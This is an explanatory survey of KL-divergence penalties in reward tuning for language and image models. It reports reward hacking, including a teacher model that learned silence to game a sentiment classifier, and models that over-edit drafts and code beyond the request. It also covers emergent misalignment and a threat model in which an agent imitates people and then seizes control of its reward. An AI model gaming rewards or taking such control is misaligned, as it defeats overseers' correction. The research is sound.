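Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of movement to the amount of preference data. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards.

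The limit from $K$ applies even with perfect knowledge of the reward. An average gain of $2\sigma$ requires at least 2 nats, and $4\sigma$ requires at least 8, so a model that barely moves can't improve much. The limit from $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the model has no information about the rest. Beyond that point, moving further can't raise the limit, although the proof doesn't show that it must do harm.

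The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, whereas real reward models can often generalize from one answer to another. Still, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted experiments well, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. In these experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and the largest dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt. If only those 300 are relevant to a prompt, the useful KL budget is about 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 8.7 nats.

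## Can a small measured distance hide a large change in behaviour?

Even a shift far below those budgets can include a serious change in behaviour. Suppose a reference model, asked a common medical question, advises doubling a dangerous dose one time in a million. After tuning, it does so 1% of the time, and all other answers become slightly rarer. A chatbot asked this question a million times a day would go from about one dangerous answer a day to about 10,000.

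| Measure | Value | What an evaluator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| KL(tuned‖reference) | 0.08 nats | One answer is almost no evidence of which model wrote it |
| KL(reference‖tuned) | 0.01 nats | The tuned model still gives all the old answers |
| Total variation | 0.01 | With the same seeds, 99 answers in 100 could be identical |
| Chi-squared | 100 | Some answer has become far more common |

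All four conclusions are correct, but the first three would probably lead an evaluator to approve the model. If the answer had started out a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would be only 0.07 nats higher, while chi-squared would be 100,000. But chi-squared doesn't show whether a change is dangerous, because it would be just as high if the newly common answer were a harmless joke.

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence can rank changes in opposite orders. Best-of-16 sampling can have about 22 times the KL divergence of the dangerous-dose example, but at most about a fourteenth of its chi-squared divergence.

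Evaluators usually have to estimate these values from samples. A sample of fifty answers from the tuned model has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and the simple estimates of KL and chi-squared are then both close to zero. Amini and colleagues' estimator is less vulnerable to this because it can detect the change at the point where the dangerous answer branches off from the sampled one.

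### Extreme errors in the reward

Training would favour such a change if the reward model greatly overrated the rare answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a model can exploit such errors with almost no KL divergence from its baseline. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks at least exponentially as the value grows, while in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

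Their construction picks a high reward $t$ and raises the share of outputs that score above it to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Each of those outputs earns more than $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward}>t)},$$

where $P$ is the probability under the reference model. The table shows the cost for $c=10$ if that probability is $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

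| Threshold $t$ | Share above it after tuning | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so a model can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no divergence from its baseline. If the true reward is light-tailed, a model that has moved so little can't have gained much of it. Kwa and colleagues call this result, unlimited proxy reward with no real benefit, catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

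"Catastrophic" here means the optimization achieves nothing useful. If very bad outcomes are also light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence rules out a large fall in average true reward too. But if the possible harm is heavy-tailed, the same construction works in reverse, and the average loss can be enormous even when the KL divergence is tiny.

A KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best model under the penalty can then reach any level of true reward as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward has no upper limit. If the errors are not independent, large ones may occur mostly in mediocre outputs. Mediocre outputs with large errors would then get the highest scores, and true reward would stop improving. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward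 fall.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

The researchers also searched for text that the larger reward model would score very highly. The best they found scored 1.9 points above the level for Llama's own text, but Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats.

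These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely with reward models like these, but they don't rule it out, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Even with heavy-tailed errors, training might not find the low-KL solutions. Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but then a trading program, for example, would receive no further penalty for losses beyond the cap.

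### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The reference model may be a poor guide to what is safe. A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training data. Training makes KL(people‖imitation) small, which ensures that the model gives a reasonable probability to the things people do, but it may still give some probability to things people never do.

Suppose doctors never recommend a dangerous dose, a model imitating them recommends it once in a million times, and tuning raises that rate to 1%. KL(doctors‖imitation) is 0.000001 nats and KL(tuned‖imitation) is 0.08 nats, but KL(tuned‖doctors) is infinite.

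Cohen and colleagues prove that in unfamiliar situations, behaviour can change greatly while staying a small measured distance from even an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computer program that could explain the human behaviour it has seen, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues near-maximal reward. The imitator can't rule out the variant, because both programs have made the same predictions so far.

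If the variant takes $k$ more bits to write than the original program, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-k}$ times the original's weight. An agent could therefore imitate people until the event and then switch to near-maximal reward, while its total distance from the imitator stays at or below $k\log 2$ nats. For 100 extra bits, this limit is about 69 nats, however long the agent continues afterwards. The distance is smallest when both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

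More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward would be harmful, for example because the agent could get it by taking control of how people set its reward.

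### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained language model. They trained a small network to adjust Mixtral's word choices when Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The network had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

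With a budget of either 10 or 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student often responded with silence too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher also removed the blank lines between turns, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent as reliably.

The first few turns used most of the KL budget. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so further empty replies add little to the KL divergence. The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, which halved the budget per token. The teacher's replies were empty about as often as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence rather than the per-token average.

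GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the model that had moved less.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned or 10 nats | Untuned, 84.7% | Untuned, 71.0% |
| Untuned or 20 nats | Untuned, 88.7% | Untuned, 96.0% |
| 10 or 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Ten nats is about as far as best-of-60,000 sampling moves a model, but over 256 tokens it is only 0.04 nats per token.

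Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run, and that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment supports the idea that a small measured distance is enough for an agent to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

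### Limiting the states a model reaches

Developers could respond by penalizing chi-squared divergence instead. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the reference model, the minimum improvement in true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues derived is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the gain in proxy reward, $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference model. With a correlation of 0.9 and the chi-squared value of 100 from the dangerous dose, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 4.4 standard deviations. For best-of-16 sampling, a rise of 1.2 standard deviations is enough, and the actual rise is about 1.8 if the proxy reward is normally distributed.

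An ordinary KL penalty compares the trained model's choices with the reference model's in each situation, but small differences in choices can add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to saving money on insulin. A model that gave slightly less insulin than the reference model made similar choices at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized changes in how often the model reached each state and took each action there instead.

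The table shows the true reward for this task, for a traffic simulation and for a chatbot. Higher values are better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
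| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | — |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | — |

In the glucose task, penalizing changes in states and actions made a large difference, while replacing KL with chi-squared made very little. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing changes in actions alone already has the same effect as penalizing changes in both. Chi-squared led KL there by 0.13, less than the spread between KL runs (0.27). Penalizing changes in both states and actions may therefore help mainly with agents that take many steps.

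These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which developers couldn't identify without knowing the true reward. The researchers also had to train a second network to estimate how much the distribution of states had changed, and such an estimate could miss states the model seldom reaches.

### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL divergence but replacing the reference model with a more cautious imitator. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible explanations of the human behaviour. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Its probabilities can therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it requests help from a person.

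If the imitator's set of candidate explanations includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, and it rules out anything the person would never do. With suitable settings, the correct explanation is very likely to stay in the set if it was there from the start.

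The imitator asks for help less often over time, but Cohen and colleagues didn't know how to build one in practice. They suggested that a group of models might approximate it, but were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important explanation. So much caution could also prevent a model from greatly surpassing the people it imitates.

### Measuring distance outside the training task

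Developers can also choose which prompts to compute the penalty on. *RL's Razor* measured KL divergence on the new task, but harmful changes may appear on other tasks. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow harmful behaviour, such as giving subtly harmful medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Research on this mostly uses supervised fine-tuning, not reward optimization, but it tests whether a KL penalty can prevent side effects outside the training task.

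*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applied a KL penalty to the training examples. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 19.8% of general questions without the penalty and 1.6% with it. But the penalty also reduced bad answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 35.8%, so the model had learned less of the narrow task.

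The penalty can prevent a model from learning a useful task. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve 30% to 38% of algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. With it, the model solved at most 1%. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

A penalty on unrelated prompts leaves the model freer to learn the task. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in nine experiments where the training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the examples gave reckless advice in French about extreme sports. The goal was a model that answered in French on other topics too, without becoming generally harmful.

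Of the four existing methods that Riché and colleagues compared, the KL penalty was the weakest on average, even though they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment. The averages had wide margins of error. The penalty suppresses wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, because a wanted change, such as answering an ordinary prompt in French, is also a departure from the reference model. Riché and colleagues note that such a penalty looks stronger in tests where the new behaviour should stay within the training task.

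Test prompts unrelated to the training data can also fail to reveal the harm. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string. Another version was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisoned fish dishes. It gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

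Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, found the same problem after mixing general safety examples into the training data. This was a simpler version of the remedy Kaczér and colleagues had recommended. After training on bad medical advice, 5.6% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful. Adding one sentence about a medical situation before the question raised this to 58.2%.

They then replaced half of the safety examples with copies of the other half. In each copy, they added a sentence from the medical training prompts to the request and kept the safe answer. This reduced the rate for questions with a medical sentence to 12.8%. Using sentences from everyday conversations also reduced it, to 22.3%.

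Neither study tested a KL penalty, but a penalty computed on neutral prompts could easily miss the same behaviour. The results suggest measuring distance on ordinary requests that include details from the training data. For a model fine-tuned on medical data, for example, an evaluator could mention a new prescription and then ask for road trip ideas. If developers can't guess which details matter, they could search for the most affected words, as DriftScope does for image models.

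## Is the untuned model's output a fair stand-in for what the user wants?

Measuring distance on well-chosen prompts shows where tuning has changed a model, but not whether the user would mind. A user who supplies a draft or a photograph shows what to keep, but one who supplies only a prompt doesn't. In that case, a penalty on distance treats the untuned model's output as the thing to preserve, which makes sense only if that model already did roughly what the user asked.

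### Asking for an ugly picture

Requests that go against popular taste are a good test, because the picture that follows the prompt then differs from the one a reward model would score highly. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs so that each asked for two to four unattractive qualities, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Each image model then generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

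HPSv3, a later version of the HPS reward, scored both pictures against the original caption. It gives higher scores to conventionally attractive pictures, so a large drop in score suggests that the model followed the rewritten prompt. A judging model also scored the pictures on the qualities in the request, and a larger drop in that score likewise means that the model followed the prompt more closely.

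| Image model | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, unattractive request | Fall in HPSv3 | Fall in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| SD3.5 tuned for correct objects | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.26 |
| SD3.5 tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
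| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.14 |
| Playground | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 3.26 |

DanceFlux overrode the request about 64% of the time: its picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. A vision-language model that agreed well with human raters made these judgments.

The SD3.5 rows best isolate the effect of tuning because both tuned versions started from the same published model. Tuning for correct objects made little difference. Tuning on PickScore nearly halved the fall in HPSv3 but reduced the fall in the judge's score by only 14%. The tuned model therefore still followed much of the request while keeping its pictures polished.

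DanceFlux and PrefFlux both started from FLUX.1-dev, but Guo and colleagues think its developers had probably already tuned it for looks. If so, those rows show only the effect of further tuning. Krea started from a different, rawer version of FLUX, which may be why it complied better than FLUX.1-dev despite its own preference tuning. Scores for SDXL and Playground fell by about the same amount, though any difference between them could have many causes because they come from different developers.

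For these requests, a model closer to the untuned SD3.5 would probably have served the user better than the PickScore version. But the untuned model isn't a very high standard. Google's Nano Banana made pictures about as attractive as FLUX.1-dev's from ordinary captions, and it complied far more fully than FLUX.1-dev when asked for unattractive pictures.

### How reward models score a faithful picture

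Guo and colleagues also gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both pictures, to see which picture each model scored higher. They counted a model as correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that the vision-language model had rated a better match.

| Model | Picked the better match |
|---|---|
| BLIP (image–text matching) | 97% |
| CLIP (image–text matching) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
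| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

One prompt described a badly lit, noisy picture without background detail. HPSv3 scored the matching picture 0.17 and the conventional one 11.56. BLIP and CLIP, which several of the reward models build on, did not have this problem, so the prompts weren't too complicated for models of this kind.

PickScore and GPT-5-Chat each picked the better match 85% of the time on this test, but tuning on PickScore made SD3.5 less compliant. A reward model can pick the right picture for a prompt that specifies ugliness, and tuning on that reward model can still make a generator prettify everything, perhaps because few training prompts specify anything ugly.

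### When the untuned model is the worse guide

Untuned models often follow instructions badly. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reward optimization. But it does show that a pretrained model's output can be a poor guide to what the user wants.

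Newer evidence from image models isolates the effect of the reward better. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned the open model FLUX.2-dev and entered it in Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two pictures without knowing which models made them. The tuned model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133, a 69-point gap that means people would choose the tuned model's picture about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger model, gained only about 20 points.

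These gains depended on a carefully combined reward. When Ban and colleagues tuned Ideogram-4 on their preference reward alone, an AI judge chose the tuned picture over the untuned one in 27% of comparisons.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split. Annotators rated 5.3% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures excellent overall. Four versions tuned on HPSv2.1 all scored higher on HPS than the original, but annotators rated only 3.1% to 4.7% of their pictures excellent. One of the four used DanceGRPO, the method behind DanceFlux.

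Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, scores the same picture under two versions of the prompt, one with added words for a wanted quality, such as realism, and one with added words for its opposite. Training increases the difference between the two scores, so a flaw that raises both equally does not increase the reward. The HPS score stayed at the original model's level, while the share of excellent pictures rose to 29.4%.

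People may therefore prefer either the tuned model or its baseline, depending largely on the reward. In *HPSv3++* (2026), two versions of another image model differed only in the reward used for tuning, and people preferred one of them in 77.5% of comparisons. The quality of the baseline also matters. In the Janus-Pro study, tuning on HPS improved the weaker model's prompt-following but not the stronger one's.

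### How GARDO loosens the penalty

He and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model blocks improvements and becomes a bigger obstacle over time. As the tuned model improves, it moves further from the reference, until the penalty outweighs the reward and learning stalls. Their method, GARDO, changes standard GRPO training in three ways.

To choose which pictures to penalize, GARDO ranks each one against the rest of its batch on the reward used for training and on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If a picture of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on legible text, the training reward, but only 20% on Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.70. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on all three has an uncertainty of zero. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain pictures, starting with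 the top 10% and adjusting that share slightly during training.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at the latest.

Finally, GARDO encourages variety among good pictures. It measures each picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies the picture's training weight by that distance only if the picture scored above the group's average, so a bad picture gets no extra weight for being unusual.

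He et al. tested GARDO on SD3.5 Medium. They used HPSv3 as a held-out reward, meaning one not used in training, and measured variety as the average DINO distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Training | Correct objects | HPSv3 | Variety | Legible text | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
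| GRPO, fixed reference | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO reached almost the same proxy reward as GRPO without a penalty, and avoided most of the damage GRPO did. The comparison with a fixed reference is less clear, because the model trained with one had higher HPSv3 scores but learned less of the task. With another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO had higher HPSv3 scores and learned more of the task than the fixed-reference model, even though that model trained for three times as long. But GARDO's outputs in that test were a third less varied than the untuned model's.

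He and colleagues did not ask people to rate the pictures. They also count Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among their held-out measures, although GARDO uses both to help choose which pictures to penalize.

The counting test is the clearest case where staying close to the untuned model keeps users from getting what they want. Models trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO succeeded 9% of the time with a strong penalty for moving away from the untuned model, 27% with a weaker one and 28% with none, while GARDO reached 38%. A user who wants ten candles on a cake would usually get the wrong number from a model kept close to the untuned one.

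### What a moving reference gives up

Theory gives some support for replacing the reference. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a model initially gives a best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward rises, and the model then takes exponentially long to recover it. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect score also allows the collapse. If the reference is replaced, the penalty can be strong at every stage and the model can still reach the best answer.

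But each replacement also forgives the distance covered so far. If every round of training reached its optimum, the distribution after $k$ rounds would be

$$p_k(y)\propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the optimum for a single penalty of strength $\beta/k$. In the earlier example, the fox story's reward was 0.1 above the lighthouse story's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one round multiplies the odds in favour of the fox by 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by 22,000.

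Real training doesn't reach these optima, and the path it takes seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which gives this derivation, reports that replacing the reference led to a significantly higher true reward than weakening the penalty.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, nevertheless recommends keeping the original reference if its purpose is to protect the original model's abilities. A longer GARDO run suggests why, since accuracy on objects, which the run didn't train, fell from 0.65 to 0.60 between steps 600 and 1,400, while accuracy on legible text rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

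*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) keeps the penalty but weakens it for outputs with above-average rewards. This is riskier than GARDO's approach when the reward is faulty, because it also weakens the penalty for outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Wanted and unwanted change

A change is wanted if it brings the output closer to what the user asked for or would have chosen, and unwanted if it moves the output further away. No distance measure can distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, because it compares outputs only with each other, not with the request. If the untuned model draws eight candles, pictures with six and ten candles may be equally far from that output, whichever number the user asked for.

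| Request | Untuned picture | Tuned picture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake with ten candles | Eight candles | Ten candles | Wanted |
| A gloomy, badly lit kitchen | Gloomy kitchen | Sunny kitchen | Unwanted |
| A country road in an Impressionist style | Empty road | Road with a woman walking | Depends on the user |

The prompt itself is enough to decide the first two cases. To check automatically whether a picture matches its prompt, Ban and colleagues had a language model turn each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object is present. A second model answered the questions for each picture, and the share of yes answers became part of the reward.

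Such questions reward what is present, so a model can raise its score by adding things. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a model tuned with these questions also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unrequested content. Applying the added questions to every prompt removed harmless background detail, so the team used them only when a classifier judged that the user wanted the prompt followed strictly. This restriction raised the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one from 60% to 64%.

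They also made good use of the untuned model's output to help detect drift. Their tuned model tended to turn illustrations into photographs, and it's hard to tell from a single picture whether it looks too photographic. So they had a judge compare each tuned picture with the untuned model's picture for the same prompt. They did this only when the prompt asked for a non-photographic style, because whether the drift is unwanted depends on the prompt. If the tuned picture looked more like a photograph, it lost any bonus from the preference reward.

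Prompt agreement isn't enough on its own. A version of FLUX.2-dev tuned only on the yes-or-no questions beat the untuned model in 37% of comparisons, and its pictures lost detail. Held-out rewards can catch some of this damage, as HPSv3 did in the GARDO experiments, but they are reliable only for requests they can score accurately. A faithful picture of a gloomy kitchen would score badly on HPSv3, and GARDO might select it for a penalty because Aesthetic Score would rank it low.

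People's tastes differ on pictures like the woman on the country road. Shen and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of only 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPSv2's data. HPSv3's developers trained only on pairs of pictures where they were more than 95% confident in the annotators' shared choice, which discards most of the evidence about minority tastes.

Suppose 60% of users like warm light and 40% like cold, and the untuned model produces each half the time. A model tuned to the average user might always produce warm light. Its pictures would match users' preferences 60% of the time instead of 50%, and most users would prefer it, but the other 40% would never get the cold light they like. The untuned model would still give those users warm light half the time. A developer could serve both groups better by learning each user's preference from their past choices, or by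 letting users turn the aesthetic tuning down or off, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

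## When the user supplies a draft, code or a picture, does the model change only what was asked?

When a user supplies a draft, a program or a photograph, that material is the baseline, and evaluators can check for over-editing, meaning changes the request does not require.

Most studies of over-editing test finished models, so they can show how much a model over-edits but not how much of the over-editing comes from reward tuning. The main exceptions are experiments that compare the same image editor before and after reward tuning.

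### Essays and their authors' own revisions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars with the students' own revisions. The university students wrote their essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each revised the draft after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

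When asked for a general revision, the models changed the drafts much more than the students had. The researchers measured changes in vocabulary as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies before and after revision. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3, while Claude's averaged 0.48 and GPT-5 mini's were nearly three times the students' level. The models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students rarely changed the share of any part of speech by more than 5%. Nearly all the models' revisions shifted the drafts' sentence embeddings in the same direction, while the students' revisions shifted them in many directions.

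A bigger revision isn't necessarily worse, since the experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning, and some students may have done less than the comments called for. But some of the models' changes clearly contradicted the author. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude revised this essay for grammar, it reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

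Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models make large changes even when asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections only. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the "minimal" instruction told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which isn't a request for small changes. Claude's vocabulary moved further under this instruction than in a general revision (0.57 against 0.48).

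The grammar-only instruction often came with the experts' comments, so the models had to reconcile a request to fix grammar with suggestions about content. Without the comments, the shift in meaning on one embedding measure fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. On another embedding, these grammar-only shifts were about a ninth (Gemini) and a fifth (GPT-5 mini) of those under the "minimal" instruction. Models therefore seem able to leave most of an essay alone when the request is unambiguous, but an embedding can easily miss a reversed claim like Claude's.

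The researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o mini and let them decide how to use it. The researchers classed 28 as light users, who had the model write less than 40% of the essay, and the other 27 as heavy users. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among the 45 people without access. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

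The trial assigned access to the model at random, but participants with access chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The trial is also weak evidence about over-editing, because many heavy users had no draft for the model to preserve.

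Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training models to please people in general may explain these effects. They did not compare a model before and after reward training, so this remains a guess.

### Bugs with a known repair

Researchers can create coding cases where the smallest repair is known, whereas nobody knows the smallest revision that would have satisfied an essay's author. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short, working Python functions and inserted one or two small bugs into each, such as "<" in place of "<=". The known repair reverses the inserted bugs, which in half the cases means changing a single token.

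They measured over-editing with excess edit distance:

$$E = d(\text{model's version},\,\text{buggy code}) - d(\text{known repair},\,\text{buggy code}).$$

Here $d$ is the token edit distance divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a buggy function has 40 tokens, one of them wrong. The known repair has a distance of 1/40, or 0.025. If a model corrects the token and also adds a 20-token check on the input, it makes 21 edits and produces a 60-token version, so its distance is 21/60, or 0.35, and the excess is 0.325.

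In one extreme real case, a function needed a change to only one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, each with two prompts. The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the average and four of the models with extended reasoning turned off. They measured excess edit distance only on repairs that passed the tests.

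| Model | Passed, ordinary prompt | Passed, preservation prompt | Excess, ordinary | Excess, preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| Average of all 50 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The added words reduced excess edit distance in all 50 combinations and raised the pass rate in 40. Much of the over-editing is therefore default behavior that a user can change, and making smaller repairs didn't generally reduce correctness. The word "complete" may have encouraged some additions, but it was in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference in results.

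More capable models don't necessarily edit less. Within one family of Qwen coding models, excess edit distance under the ordinary prompt rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning reduced excess editing in some models but not in others.

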